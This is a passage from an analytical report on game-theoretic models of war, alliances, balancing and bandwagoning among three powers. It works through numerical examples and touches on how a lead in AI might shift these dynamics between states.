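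War is rare even in the model. Gallop simulated 6,888,000 combinations of war costs, power and preferences, and 75,051 of them, about 1%, ended in war. The share was higher when the states' preferences were further apart and lower when their power was more unequal. These results depend on the combinations he chose to test, so they are not estimates of how often real states fight.

He also tried giving states that fight together a bonus beyond their combined power. A small bonus made little difference, a moderate one meant that the remaining wars had more participants, and a large one removed the danger of war. The core condition points in the opposite direction, since a greater advantage from combining shrinks the set of safe divisions. Stronger alliances can deter an attacker that fears intervention, but they give two states more to gain from planning an attack together. Which effect matters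 more depends on whether allies mostly respond to attacks or organise them.

### Why dividing a prize can be safer

In a footnote, Gallop finds that three states can always avoid war when they bargain over shares of a single good instead of a policy. This seems to contradict the core condition, under which such a good may have no safe division.

The difference is that Gallop's states never attack as a coordinated pair. When all three fight, each fights the other two. Each state can therefore receive a share of the good equal to its prospects in such a war, and all three avoid the cost of fighting. This would work even at a = 3, where the shares would again be 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06. But if the second and third powers can commit to fighting together, they would gain by attacking whenever the leader's share exceeds 0.45, and 0.64 is far above that. Gallop's formula corresponds to a = 1, where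 the core condition is always met, so allowing coordinated pairs would change little unless he also made wars more decisive.

In his dissertation, *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory* (2015), Gallop modelled bargaining among any number of states. He found that disputes over resources were significantly more peaceful than disputes over policy once more than two states took part.

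Ray reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, groups are prone to fight over divisible resources, but they can settle disputes over public goods, which benefit everyone in a group without being used up, if each group's opponents also form a coherent group. His groups can compensate each other with money, even for a policy they dislike, and small ones fight unusually hard for a prize they can divide among themselves. The states in Gallop's model have fixed power and cannot make such payments. Which kind of dispute is safer depends on who can combine, who can pay whom, and whether smaller parties can make up for their size with effort, so neither model justifies a general claim.

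### Do disputes with more states end in war more often?

Militarised disputes between states have become wars more often when more than two states were involved. Gallop reports that the probability of war was 0.02 for disputes between two states, about 0.10 for those among exactly three, and 0.15 for all disputes with more than two participants.

Disputes involving more states could become wars more often even if a third state had no effect on bargaining. The count includes states that joined after the fighting began, and a long war gives outsiders more time and reason to join than a brief border incident does. Disputes over important issues are also more likely both to attract other states and to become wars. Either of these could produce the pattern, so it does not show that adding a state makes war several times as likely.

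States also decide whether to attack partly by predicting who will join. Ruggiero, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, jointly estimates the decisions to attack and to join, and finds that when potential joiners are less inclined to fight, wars are smaller but attacks are more frequent. His results suggest that China is becoming less willing to go to war over Taiwan because it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to get Russian support. If he is right, records of past wars omit some of the most effective third parties, because the prospect of their joining prevented a war.

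The historical record of systems with three great powers is too short to answer this question. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that such systems are more warlike than those with two great powers or with more than three. He has only three cases, and they differ from other systems in many ways besides the number of powers.

### How war spreads from one rival to another

A leader may have separate disputes with two rivals that have no quarrel with each other. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao 2020) studies a central state in this position, located between its two enemies. If the disputes are independent and all three states have full information, the central state makes offers that both rivals accept, and there is no war.

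Nakao then lets the result in the west affect the balance of power in the east. A central state that wins in the west can move its forces east, while one that loses has fewer to send. In his first version, only the western state's war cost is hidden, so the central state may offer too little and the western state may fight. The eastern state must then decide whether to attack while the central state is fighting in the west or wait until that war ends.

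Suppose that war costs the central state 0.05 and the western state anything from 0 to 0.15, with every value equally likely. Nakao's formula then gives a one-in-three chance of war in the west. Suppose also that the eastern state would win with probability 0.50 if it attacked now. If it waited, its chance would be 0.30 after a victory for the central state in the west and 0.60 after a defeat. If those two outcomes are equally likely, its average chance from waiting is 0.45, so it attacks immediately. The central and eastern states are at war even though neither was uncertain about the other. Nakao compares this to Russia's challenge to Napoleon from 1810, when resistance in Spain was tying down French forces.

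In the second version, the eastern state has the hidden cost and also needs time before it can fight. The central state may deliberately start a war in the west by making an offer it knows its rival will reject. It wants to win quickly and then bargain in the east from a stronger position. This resembles Germany's attack on France in 1914, before Russia was ready.

In Nakao's model, the central state makes the final offer, so a peaceful settlement in the west would let it keep everything that both sides save by not fighting. It attacks in the west only if the expected improvement in its eastern position is worth more than those savings. Suppose a western war would raise its average chance of winning in the east from 0.50 to 0.68, and has an 80% chance of ending in time to matter. If the eastern prize is worth 1, the expected gain is about 0.14 (0.18 × 0.8). The central state would attack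 if the two sides' combined savings from peace in the west were 0.10, but not if they were 0.15.

For an AI leader, the comparison depends on how easily it could redirect its forces. Weapons and troops take time to move, and a quick victory frees them to face the other rival. But the leader might be able to switch computing power used for planning or cyberattacks between opponents within hours. It would then have less reason to eliminate one rival first, and the other rival would have less to gain from attacking while the leader was busy.

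### Signalling while others watch

In a two-sided dispute, a state can't show its willingness to fight merely by announcing it. But Trager (2015) found in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* that a third party's words can be informative. His model has a supporter, a weaker protégé and a target from which the protégé wants concessions. The supporter can promise help just by saying so, even in private.

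The promise is credible because a false one could leave the protégé to fight alone. A protégé that expects help makes bolder demands, which makes war more likely. A supporter that would hate to see its protégé fight alone therefore has a reason to promise help only when it intends to give it.

Trager's formulas show how delicate this is. Suppose a protégé holds 0.70 of the prize and would win a war with probability 0.30 alone or 0.75 with help. If promised help, it demands the whole prize. A target with low war costs refuses and war follows, while a target with high costs gives in. Suppose each kind of target is equally likely. A bluffing supporter would leave its protégé to fight alone, so it expects the protégé to end up with 0.65 on average. That is less than the 0.70 the protégé already holds, so the supporter doesn't promise help. A supporter that would fight, at a cost of 0.20 if war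 comes, expects 0.775 and makes the promise. The target can therefore believe a promise of help, because only a supporter that would fight makes one.

If the chance of facing a determined target were below 43%, a supporter would gain by bluffing, and nobody would believe its promise to help. Above 67%, even a sincere supporter would think the risk too great to offer help. If the supporter is so powerful that its help would make every target surrender without a fight, bluffing carries no risk, so others can't tell from its promises whether it is sincere. An AI leader could find it harder than a weaker state to make such a promise credible to an ally.

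Trager finds similar reasoning in the records of 1938 and 1939. British planners worried that a pact might make Poland less willing to compromise, which could bring on war before Britain was ready. In August 1939, Hitler argued that Poland would have been more "cocky" if Britain meant to defend it. He inferred Britain's intentions from Poland's behaviour, as the model predicts, but wrongly concluded that Britain would not fight. Trager acknowledges that nobody has tested the model's main predictions statistically.

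A state may also need to convince its enemy that it is willing to fight while showing a potential supporter that it is restrained. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* (Wolford 2020) examines this problem. If the supporter turns against the state, war becomes more costly. A modest increase discourages risky bluffing, but a large one may lead a state that really is willing to fight to hide this to keep diplomatic support. Its enemy may then underestimate its willingness to fight and refuse a reasonable demand. War is also more likely when third parties believe that the state is generally restrained.

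A leader with 45 units of power has good reason to care how the third power reacts to its threats against the second, since they could drive the third to side with the second. It may therefore soften its threats enough to reassure the third power, and leave the second unsure whether the leader would fight.

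## Does holding more than half of all power free the leader from coalitions?

In the models so far, greater power improves a state's odds but doesn't guarantee victory. Several well-known models of coalitions assume that the stronger side always wins, which is the limit of the ratio formula as decisiveness grows. Half of all power is then a sharp threshold, because a leader with 51 units out of 100 would defeat all the other states together, while one with 49 would lose to them. These models also assume that nobody can enforce a promise, so allies who win may turn on each other. The figures for the running example of 45, 35 and 20 are again this report's own calculations from each model's rules.

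### Why a threatened state might strengthen the leader

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, ask whether self-interest alone can ensure that every state survives when nothing enforces agreements. They build on a simpler, static model they developed in the 1980s. Each state has some amount of a divisible resource, wants as much of it as possible, and uses it to fight. Any group with more than half of the total can take everything the others own. The total stays fixed, though they also studied growth and preventive war.

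A group with a majority can threaten the rest by proposing a new division that benefits its own members. The target can respond with a counterthreat, a different division that tempts some of those members to change sides. The first theorem is that all states survive exactly when each is essential, meaning that it belongs to some winning coalition that would stop winning if any member left. If four states have 40, 30, 25 and 5 units, any two of the three largest already have a majority. No coalition needs the smallest state to win, so it has no counterthreat and the others can safely divide what it has.

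A state can survive and still lose most of its resources. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) explains that Niou and Ordeshook therefore distinguish system stability, in which every state survives, from resource stability, in which every state also keeps what it has. The second theorem is that the division of resources is stable only when one state has exactly half. That state and all the others combined are then equally strong, so neither side can beat the other. Any one of the others could give it a majority by joining it, but as soon as it gained anything from their victory, it would be strong enough to destroy its partner too.

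Their example has five states with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, so half the total is 150. Every state is essential, because the largest needs only one partner to pass 150 and any of the other four is big enough. Suppose a winning group threatens one of the states with 50 units. The target can give 30 units to the largest state, which then has exactly 150. The target is left with 20, but no winning group now has a reason to attack it. The largest state has little reason to hold out for more, since its partners in an attack would not have let it pass 150 either.

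In the running example, any two states have a majority, so all three are essential. If the leader and the second power threaten to divide up the third, the third can save itself by giving the leader 5 units. The leader reaches 50 without a fight, and the third power keeps 15. The second power gains nothing from this threat, but joining it is safer than being its target.

| Threatened state | Cheapest payment | Leader | Second power | Third power |
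|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third power | 5 units to the leader | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Second power | 5 units to the leader | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Leader | 15 units to the second power | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Balancing here lets every state survive, but it can also strengthen the leader. The possibility of a coalition stops the leader from going above half, but a threatened state will usually give resources to the strongest state available, because that state needs the least to reach half. The leader can still lose if the other two threaten it first. It would then have to give the second power 15 units, three times what either of the others would have to give if threatened instead.

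Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, finds that balancing can guarantee states' resources as well as their survival. In his model, members of minimal winning coalitions need not lose any resources, and if a coalition is available to deter each threat, even states outside those coalitions lose nothing. He also lists reasons this protection might fail, including technology that favours attackers, economic growth, and alliances too rigid to shift. A lead in AI could plausibly bring about the first two.

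### Can the other attacker respond in time?

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner 1986) studies a similar contest in which attacks take time. Suppose the leader and the second power attack the third, which sends all its forces against the second. The leader can then absorb the third power's resources unopposed. The second power has to stop its own attack and help the third before the leader gains a majority. How much the third power has left depends on how quickly the leader can absorb its resources and how long the second power takes to redirect its forces.

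Wagner acknowledges that a victim could do better by giving the unopposed attacker enough to reach half of all power, as in Niou and Ordeshook's example. But this works only if the other attacker has no chance to respond. If the second power learned of the third's offer to the leader before the transfer was complete, it could make its own offer, and the second and third powers would both prefer to join forces against the leader.

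Chips and factories take months to move, so the second power would probably have time to respond. The third power could send the leader an AI model in hours, but it would keep its own copy, so total power would rise. A leader with 45 of 100 units would then need 10 more to reach half (55 of 110), rather than the 5 it would need if the third power gave up what it sent.

Wagner concludes that systems of two to five states can all be stable, and that in one well-defined sense a system of three is the most stable. This is compatible with Motin's claim that systems with three great powers are unusually warlike, because a system can be stable in Wagner's sense while its members fight. Wagner also finds that a system can become less stable when states are better able to make binding agreements. In his model, the third power survives because the second cannot trust the leader to stop at its agreed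 share. If a treaty could bind the leader, the two could eliminate the third.

*Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) describes a game with the same threshold, in which wealth is the only source of power and any group with more than half of it can take the rest. The core contains only extreme divisions, in which one player owns everything or two players own half each. If the leader has 50 units, the second power 35 and the third 15, the division is outside the core because the leader and the third power could gain by robbing the second.

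They would be unwise to do so, because the leader would then have a majority and could rob the third power too. Jordan captures this foresight with the stable set, a group of divisions chosen so that no attack can turn one division in the group into another, but every division outside the group can be turned into one inside it by some attack. The stable set includes the divisions in which one power has exactly half, such as 50, 35 and 15.

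A small change in the rules removes the third power's protection. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) introduced games in which a group needs only to be stronger than its victims to take their resources, and everyone else can stay neutral. The second power could therefore use its 35 units to take the third power's 15 while the leader kept its 50 and did not intervene. When one state holds half of all power, the two smaller states are safe from each other only if they hold 25 each. A third power that gives up resources to satisfy the leader also needs some assurance that the leader will defend it.

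### The fear of being next

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) explain how three rivals can stay at peace without paying each other anything. They study the ruling group of a dictatorship, but suggest that the same concerns apply to states negotiating under the threat of war. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any group with a majority of the total power can remove the others, and a group with most of the remaining power can then do the same. Those who remain at the end share the benefits of ruling, for instance in proportion to their power.

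Suppose the second power invites the third to help remove the leader. Together they have 55 units against 45, so they would certainly win. The second power could then remove the third as well, with 35 units against 20. The third power foresees this and refuses. It would refuse the leader's invitation to attack the second power for the same reason, and the second power would refuse to join the leader against the third. The leader cannot attack both others alone, because it has 45 units against their 55. As a result, no power is removed.

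Whenever all three states have different amounts of power and the strongest has less than half, each is protected because no coalition of two would last. Once the leader has more than half, it needs no partner and removes the other two.

With four states, whether the leader survives also depends on how power is divided among its rivals. Acemoglu and colleagues compare powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The strongest state has about 45% of the total in the first case and 43% in the second. In the first case, the three weaker states remove the leader. They can trust each other to stop there, because none of them is stronger than the other two combined. In the second case, the state with 7 would dominate the states with 2 and 4 if the leader were gone, so those two have no interest in removing the leader. The top three remove the weakest state instead.

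This matters for a third power that is a bloc of middle powers. If the bloc with 20 units broke into two states with 12 and 8, the leader, the second power and the state with 12 could safely remove the state with 8. None of the three would be stronger than the other two combined, so they could remain at peace afterwards. If the bloc stayed together, none of its members would be removed.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when a bare majority is enough to win, adding or removing a single member always makes a stable group unstable. They illustrate this with the Soviet leadership, using five members with invented powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The five can coexist, but if the strongest dies, the three weakest unite to remove the member with 10. After Stalin's death in March 1953, his security chief Beria became the most powerful man in the country. His colleagues overthrew him within four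 months, and he was later executed.

The second power might overcome the third's fear by making its partner stronger. If it handed over 7.5 units before the war, each would have 27.5, and together they would still outweigh the leader. After their victory neither could remove the other, so they would share the prize equally and both would do better than in peace. Polborn and Polborn mention another study in which players destroy some of their own power to become trustworthy allies. That would not work here, because if the second power cut itself down to 20 units, the pair would have only 40 against the leader's 45. Sharing technology with a weaker ally can therefore reassure it while keeping the pair strong enough to win, though the second power has to accept an equal.

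### When the stronger side can lose

States fear being the next target in Polborn and Polborn's model, as they do in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, but in Polborn and Polborn's the stronger side can lose. Just as important, a single state can start a war and leave the third state no option of peace, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model an attack begins only after a group with a majority has agreed to it.

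Suppose the leader attacks the second power at a = 3. If the third power stays out, it has a 68% chance of facing the leader next and a 32% chance of facing the second power. It would beat the leader 8% of the time and the second power 16% of the time, which gives it an overall chance of 0.105. If it helps the second power instead, its chance is 0.102, as before.

| At a = 3 | Leader | Second power | Third power |
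|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.200 |
| Leader attacks second power, third stays out | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.105 |
| Leader attacks second power, third helps second | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.102 |

The third power therefore stays out, even though it loses about half of what it had in peace either way. The leader can expect 0.63 instead of 0.45 by attacking its rivals one at a time. It has less than half of all power and would do badly against both at once, but it never has to fight them together.

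The leader does better to attack its stronger rival first, since the weaker one will not interfere. If the leader attacked the weaker rival first, the stronger one would step in, because helping would raise its own chance of final victory from 0.36 to 0.54. In Rome's Second Triumvirate, however, Octavian moved first against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC. Mark Antony stayed out, and Octavian later defeated him as well.

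The third power prefers staying out by less than 0.004 of the prize, but the leader's prospects fall from 0.63 to 0.35 if the third power joins. It would join if a single unit of power moved to it from the second power, leaving the second with 34 and the third with 21, or if decisiveness rose from 3 to 3.2. The leader therefore can't be confident about what the third power will do. But if war costs nothing, attacking beats peace as long as the leader sees at least a 36% chance that the third will stay out.

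The paper itself, by contrast, reports that the strongest player attacks alone only when decisiveness, a, is between about 1.2 and 2. But the printed condition for the third player's decision contains a stray factor, which makes the third player seem more willing to join than the paper's own payoffs imply. Under those payoffs, the leader in the running example profits from a lone attack on the second power when a is between about 1.4 and 3.1.

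Losses from fighting would make the third power more cautious. Suppose each fight reduces every participant's payoff by 0.05. A third power that joins the second loses 0.05 fighting the leader and, if they win, another 0.05 fighting its ally, while one that stays out loses 0.05 only in the final fight. Its advantage from staying out grows from less than 0.004 to about 0.036. The leader still expects 0.54 from attacking, more than its 0.45 in peace.

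But very high costs can have the opposite effect. If a war between the second and third powers would be so destructive that neither would start one, they could defeat the leader and then share the prize in proportion to their power. The third power would expect 0.23 before subtracting the costs of the war against the leader, more than its 0.20 in peace, so it might agree to a joint attack that it would otherwise refuse. This could happen if both allies had nuclear weapons, although a leader with nuclear weapons of its own would presumably deter the attack.

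The third power's 0.10 is far below the 0.51 it could demand if deals were enforceable, but it would regain much of its leverage if it could receive a transfer in advance and keep it whatever happened. Once the leader has attacked, the second power would gain about 0.27 from the third's help and the leader would lose about the same amount, so each would give far more than 0.004 to influence the third power's choice.

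The same three powers are peaceful in one model and at war in the other. Uncertain outcomes explain only part of the difference. In Polborn and Polborn's model, even as decisiveness grows and the stronger side becomes almost certain to win, the second power still attacks the leader because it knows that once it does, the third will have to help. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, peace depends on states being unable to force their neighbours to choose sides. According to Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, scholars have argued that equal power prevents war, that unequal power prevents it, and that the distribution makes no difference, and each claim follows from some plausible set of premises.

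### How sharp is the threshold?

Once the stronger side can lose, nothing dramatic happens at half. The table gives the leader's chance of beating all the other states combined.

| Leader's power share | a = 1 | a = 3 | a = 10 | Stronger side always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 49 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1 |
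| 70 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1 |

Half of all power is still the threshold above which a leader would rather fight everyone at once than accept a peace that gives it a share equal to its power. Polborn and Polborn prove that this holds whenever decisiveness is above 1. But the gain just above half is small. At a = 3, a leader with 51 units expects 0.53 from such a war, so attacking would be worse than peace if fighting reduced that payoff by 0.05. With that reduction, the leader needs about 53 units before attacking is worthwhile.

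The threshold also changes if the combined power of allies differs from the sum of their individual power. Suppose that distance, incompatible equipment and divided command let the second and third powers use only 80% of their combined strength. They would have 44 effective units against the leader's 45, so a leader with less than half of all power would be stronger than the coalition. Having more members can also strengthen a coalition. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) describes versions of Jordan's game in which a group's size adds to its power. If each state contributed 20 units just by taking part, a leader would need more than 60% of the resources to outweigh two opponents.

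A state also has some strength that it keeps when it loses its wealth, such as a large population or terrain that is hard to occupy. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, add this kind of strength to the model. Two states can then divide everything between them and be safe from attack only if the third has no such strength, since otherwise it could help one of them defeat the other. Even taking everything may not make a leader safe. If it owned all 100 units of resources and had 20 units of this strength, two rivals with no resources but 70 units of strength each could together overthrow it. Kerber and colleagues find that with three players of unequal strength, a stable set often doesn't exist.

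Finally, states have to estimate each other's power. Suppose that the stronger side always wins, and that the leader's estimated share of all power is 53%, but its true share could equally well be anywhere from 48% to 58%. The leader then has an 80% chance of being stronger than everyone else combined, so if it fought them all, it would have a 20% chance of losing even though luck plays no part in battle.

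Raising the leader to exactly half is therefore dangerous for a threatened state. If the leader has 47 units when everyone believes it has 45, the third power's gift of 5 brings it to 52, and it can take everything. But a smaller gift might leave the leader below half and still willing to join an attack. The mistake is less serious if the outcomes of fights are uncertain, since at a = 3 a leader with 52 units would beat the other two only 56% of the time.

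## When does a weaker state join the leader instead of opposing it?

When the leader and the second power are in conflict, the third power can balance by helping the second power, bandwagon by helping the leader, or wait while the other two fight. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz expected states to balance against power. In a later essay, quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Waltz wrote that "success leads to failure", because a state that gathers too much power drives others to oppose it.

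In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt agreed that states usually balance and rarely bandwagon, but argued that they respond to threats and not to power alone. He considered a state more threatening if it is powerful, nearby, well equipped to attack, and apparently aggressive. The theory could explain why the winning coalitions in both world wars were larger than they needed to be.

Walt's change affects what counts as bandwagoning. Suppose the second power is nearby and seems aggressive, while the leader is far away and seems content with what it has. A third power that sides with the leader is then bandwagoning by Waltz's standard but balancing by Walt's.

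Schweller objects that both sides of this debate treat balancing and bandwagoning as two ways of seeking safety. He argues that states balance to avoid losses but usually bandwagon to gain something, such as a share of the leader's conquests. Walt's definition of bandwagoning as giving in to a threat therefore leaves out unthreatened states that join the strong side because they like what it offers.

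Schweller also cites an old distinction between two roles for a state that can tip the balance: a balancer tries to preserve a stalemate between the rivals, while a kingmaker sells its support to the highest bidder. The third power in the earlier bidding example is a kingmaker. In a study of the Middle East during the Cold War, Walt found little evidence that states choose allies to obtain economic or military aid. His finding is a reason to doubt that money alone would decide which side a state joins.

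Other critics of Walt pointed to domestic politics. Deborah Larson argued that a weak government may join a great power because this can end foreign support for its domestic opponents and bring economic help. Robert Kaufman argued that democracies are slow to balance, and pointed to their response to Hitler in the 1930s. Walt replied that states with weak governments are weak states, which he already expected to bandwagon more often, and that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938. Schweller thinks Walt answered these critics well. But if weak governments fear their opponents at home more than a foreign power, a leader could win their support without giving up any of the disputed prize.

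### A stronger ally takes more

In Krainin's model of alignment, a stronger ally makes a pair more threatening to the state outside it but also demands a larger share of what the pair gets. States form bandwagoning alliances when each additional unit of a partner's resources leaves them better off within the alliance, and balancing alliances when it leaves them worse off.

In the running example, with power shares of 45, 35 and 20, the division of the winnings can change which side the third power joins. The figures are this report's illustrations, not results from Krainin's model. At a = 3, the third power wins with probability 0.86 alongside the leader and 0.65 alongside the second power. The table shows its expected winnings from each alliance, before any losses from war.

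| How victorious allies divide the prize | Third power joins the second power | Third power joins the leader |
|---|---|---|
| By fighting each other | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| In proportion to their power | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The third power gets 0.20 in either case | 0.13 | 0.17 |

If the allies fight over the prize, the third power does better by joining the second power, because the leader would be harder to beat in that fight. If they divide the prize in proportion to their power, the third power gets 36% of it by joining the second power and 31% by joining the leader. It gives up little by choosing the stronger partner, so it joins the leader.

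A leader can therefore attract the third power by making its promises more credible. Suppose the leader offers 0.20 of the prize after a joint victory, and the third power would have to fight for its share if the leader broke its word. If the third power doesn't trust the second power at all, it can expect 0.10 from balancing. The leader's offer is better if the leader is at least 31% likely to keep it. If the second power makes the same offer and is equally trustworthy, the third power joins the leader when each is more than 42% likely to keep its promise. The second power could respond by offering more, as in the earlier bidding.

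A weaker state needs far less trust in the leader to join it when the leader is dominant. With power shares of 70, 20 and 10, joining the second power gives the third less than a 1% chance of ending up with the prize. If the leader offers the third power 0.10 of the prize, a roughly 5% chance that it will keep its promise is enough to make joining the leader the better choice.

These calculations all hold each state's power fixed. Wagner's *Bargaining, War, and Alliances* (2004) also studies three states that can form coalitions, but concludes that they balance, if at all, to reduce the risk from possible outside changes in military power. In his model, balancing can make bandwagoning more likely, and a system can be stable without any balancing.

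If settlements already reflect what each state would get by fighting, a third power seems to have little reason to oppose the leader merely because the leader is strong. It may still worry that a technical breakthrough will make its settlement obsolete. If the second power seems more likely to make that breakthrough, this worry could lead the third power to side with the leader.

Krainin's model is static, so its balancing alliances can't be a response to future changes in power. Wagner's conclusion therefore can't hold under every reasonable set of assumptions. When a third power opposes the leader, an analyst using Krainin's model would ask how the allies would share the gains, while one using Wagner's would ask which changes in power the third power fears.

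### When waiting pays

A state that waits avoids the losses of the first war and may face a weaker opponent afterwards. Political scientists call this buck-passing when the state leaves others to deal with a threat. In the earlier example based on the model of Polborn and Polborn, the third power did slightly better by waiting than by helping the second power against the leader. But that example assumed that the winner of the first war would end it with exactly as much power as it had at the start.

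The result changes completely if the war weakens the winner or lets it absorb the loser's power. The table gives the third power's chance of eventually taking the prize at a = 3, assuming the survivors fight each other after every victory. When two allies win together, their power grows or shrinks in the same proportion, so their odds against each other stay the same.

| Effect of the first war on the winners | Third power waits | Third power joins the second power | Third power joins the leader |
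|---|---|---|---|
| They lose 30% of their power | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Their power does not change | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| They absorb the loser's power | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Waiting is therefore attractive if the other two states are likely to exhaust each other in a long war, but dangerous if one is likely to conquer the other. If the winner takes over the loser's power, the third state will face an opponent four times as strong as itself. Captured chip factories and data centres would add to the winner's power if they survived the fighting, and software could be even easier to take over. But both sides would have strong reasons to destroy whatever they expected to lose.

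The choice also depends on how well allies fight together. In the alignment chapter of *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), Powell examines how far joined forces exceed the sum of their parts. The running example at a = 1 shows why this matters. If winners absorb the loser's power and joined forces only equal the sum of their parts, the third power can expect 0.20 from each of its three choices.

If combining adds 20% to the allies' power while they fight together, the third power can expect 0.216 from joining the second power, 0.212 from joining the leader, and 0.20 from waiting. If poor coordination instead reduces the allies' power by 20%, it can expect 0.180 from joining the second power and 0.184 from joining the leader, so it waits, which is still worth 0.20. The advantage of combining mainly determines whether the third power takes a side. It has much less effect on which side it takes,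 because either partner offers the same advantage.

### Allies that distrust each other

Some earlier models assume that victorious allies will certainly fight each other. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, instead assume that allies break with each other with probability v. If they do, all three states fight separately, and the former allies can't make a new alliance with the outsider.

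Each state in this model divides its resources between arms and its economy. The odds of winning follow the ratio formula at a = 1. An alliance that wins takes whatever its opponent did not spend on arms, and its members divide these gains in proportion to their military contributions. An ally's arms therefore protect both members, but they also increase that ally's share of the gains and strengthen its position if the alliance breaks up.

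Suppose all three states have equal resources. If two of them form an alliance that can't break, each leaves part of the burden to the other. Niou and Zeigler's formulas give the allies only a 44% chance of winning, even though they have two-thirds of the resources. If the alliance has a 25% chance of breaking, each ally spends about a quarter more on arms, and their chance of winning rises to 50%. Some distrust makes the alliance stronger because neither ally can safely leave its defence to the other, which Niou and Zeigler call the alliance paradox.

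The allies gain very little from this. Each one's expected payoff rises from 0.123 to 0.125 of all the resources in the system, because the extra arms use up much of the benefit. The outsider's payoff falls by far more, from 0.31 to 0.25. A leader should therefore be careful about encouraging distrust between its rivals, because a little distrust may lead them to arm more heavily without driving them apart.

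Distrust between allies can also shift the burden of arming onto the weaker one. In one example, two allies have 46% and 29% of all resources, and their alliance has a 50% chance of breaking. The stronger ally spends 35% of its resources on arms, while the weaker one spends 45% because it has more to fear if they fall out. This is the opposite of the common complaint that small allies leave large ones to pay for the common defence.

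For this reason, Niou and Zeigler conclude that a small state should "bandwagon with friends but balance with enemies". They consider a state with 30% of all resources that can ally with either an equal or a state with 40%. Even if the risk of a break is 50% with the equal and 25% with the larger state, the alliance with the equal is worth more to it (0.123 versus 0.107).

The paper's second example is meant to show when the small state should bandwagon. The risk of a break is now 95% with its equal and only 5% with the larger state. But the paper's payoff formula gives the small state 0.113 for balancing and 0.111 for bandwagoning, so balancing is still slightly better. Bandwagoning would be better only if the risk with the larger state were below 2%, with the other risk still at 95%.

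If the power shares in the running example represent resources, the third power also does better to balance in this model. When neither alliance can break, joining the second power is worth 0.091 to it and joining the leader is worth 0.087. A 10% risk of a break leaves the value of joining the second power almost the same but reduces the value of joining the leader to 0.080. When alliances can't break, the second power also prefers the third power to the leader as a partner, so the two would agree to combine.

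In this model, the leader can't offer the third power an advance payment or a better share of the winnings. It also can't reduce the risk of a break by giving up some of its freedom of action. These omissions favour balancing, because the leader might otherwise compensate the third power for the danger of having a strong partner.

States can also protect themselves against a dangerous ally by cooperating with other states. Niou and Zeigler describe how Saudi Arabia and several smaller Arab states helped finance Iraq's war against Iran, which began in 1980. Iraq had long claimed territory in the Gulf, so these states also formed the Gulf Cooperation Council among themselves and moved closer to the United States. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

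### Changing sides and urging concessions

A third power may change its initial choice. In *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition*, Powell (2017) studies a war in which two sides fight until one gives up, and each knows something the other doesn't. The third party cares who wins and, if it takes sides, also wants to be on the winning side. It may profit or lose from the fighting while the war continues. Powell finds a "boomerang" effect that tends to make alignment decisions unpredictable and coalitions unstable over time.

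A much simpler calculation shows how these two motives can leave a third power close to indifferent. Suppose, at a = 3, that a victory for the second power is worth 0.10 to the third power whether or not it helped, and that being on the winning side is worth another 0.20. The third power can then expect 0.194 from joining the second power and 0.186 from joining the leader. If the second power loses just 2 of its 35 units, joining the leader becomes slightly better, at 0.188 against 0.186, so even a small defeat could lose the second power an ally.

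Powell also warns that it is hard to estimate the effects of intervention from past wars because third parties choose which side to join. If they tend to join the side that already looks likely to win, for example, the sides they join will often win even if their help made little difference.

An ally can also influence a dispute without fighting or changing sides. In *To Concede or to Resist?*, Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014) use a three-player model to show that a target's alliances affect both the challenger's demand and the target's response. A target that values its alliance may concede because its ally wants a settlement.

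In the running example at a = 1, the second power can expect 0.39 from fighting the leader alone. Suppose its alliance with the third power is worth 0.05 to it for other reasons, and the third power threatens to end the alliance and stay out of the war unless the second power settles. The second power would then accept as little as 0.34. The leader could demand 0.66 instead of 0.61, so it would benefit from its rival's alliance.

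If the third power were willing to fight, the second power could expect 0.50 from war and would reject such a demand. So we can't tell from an alliance alone whether the third power is making things harder for the leader. A third power that wants to avoid war might sign a treaty with the second power, but its reluctance to fight could still help the leader get most of what it wants.

### When opposition looks hopeless

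The theories of balancing and bandwagoning may apply at different levels of power. Fiammenghi argues in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* that as a state's share of power grows, its security, meaning its chance of survival, rises, then falls, then rises again.

A weak state that grows stronger becomes a more useful ally and a harder target. At first, its enemies have little reason to combine, because the danger is too small to justify the effort of coordinating. As it keeps growing, its allies begin to fear its control over them more than they fear their common enemies. Some leave, neutral states take sides against it, and each further increase in its power makes it less safe. If it continues to grow despite this opposition, it may become too powerful for any coalition to defeat. Other states then have little choice but to join it, or "bandwagon."

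Fiammenghi places the first turning point at about one-third of the military power in the system, a figure he borrows from research on Europe's continental powers. He calls this a first approximation and expects the figure to be higher in a system with two great powers. The second turning point would be 50% if states could combine without friction, but because alliances always involve some, he reduces it to about 45%. By his estimate, the United States was already past this point after the Soviet Union collapsed, which would explain why other states didn't form a coalition against it.

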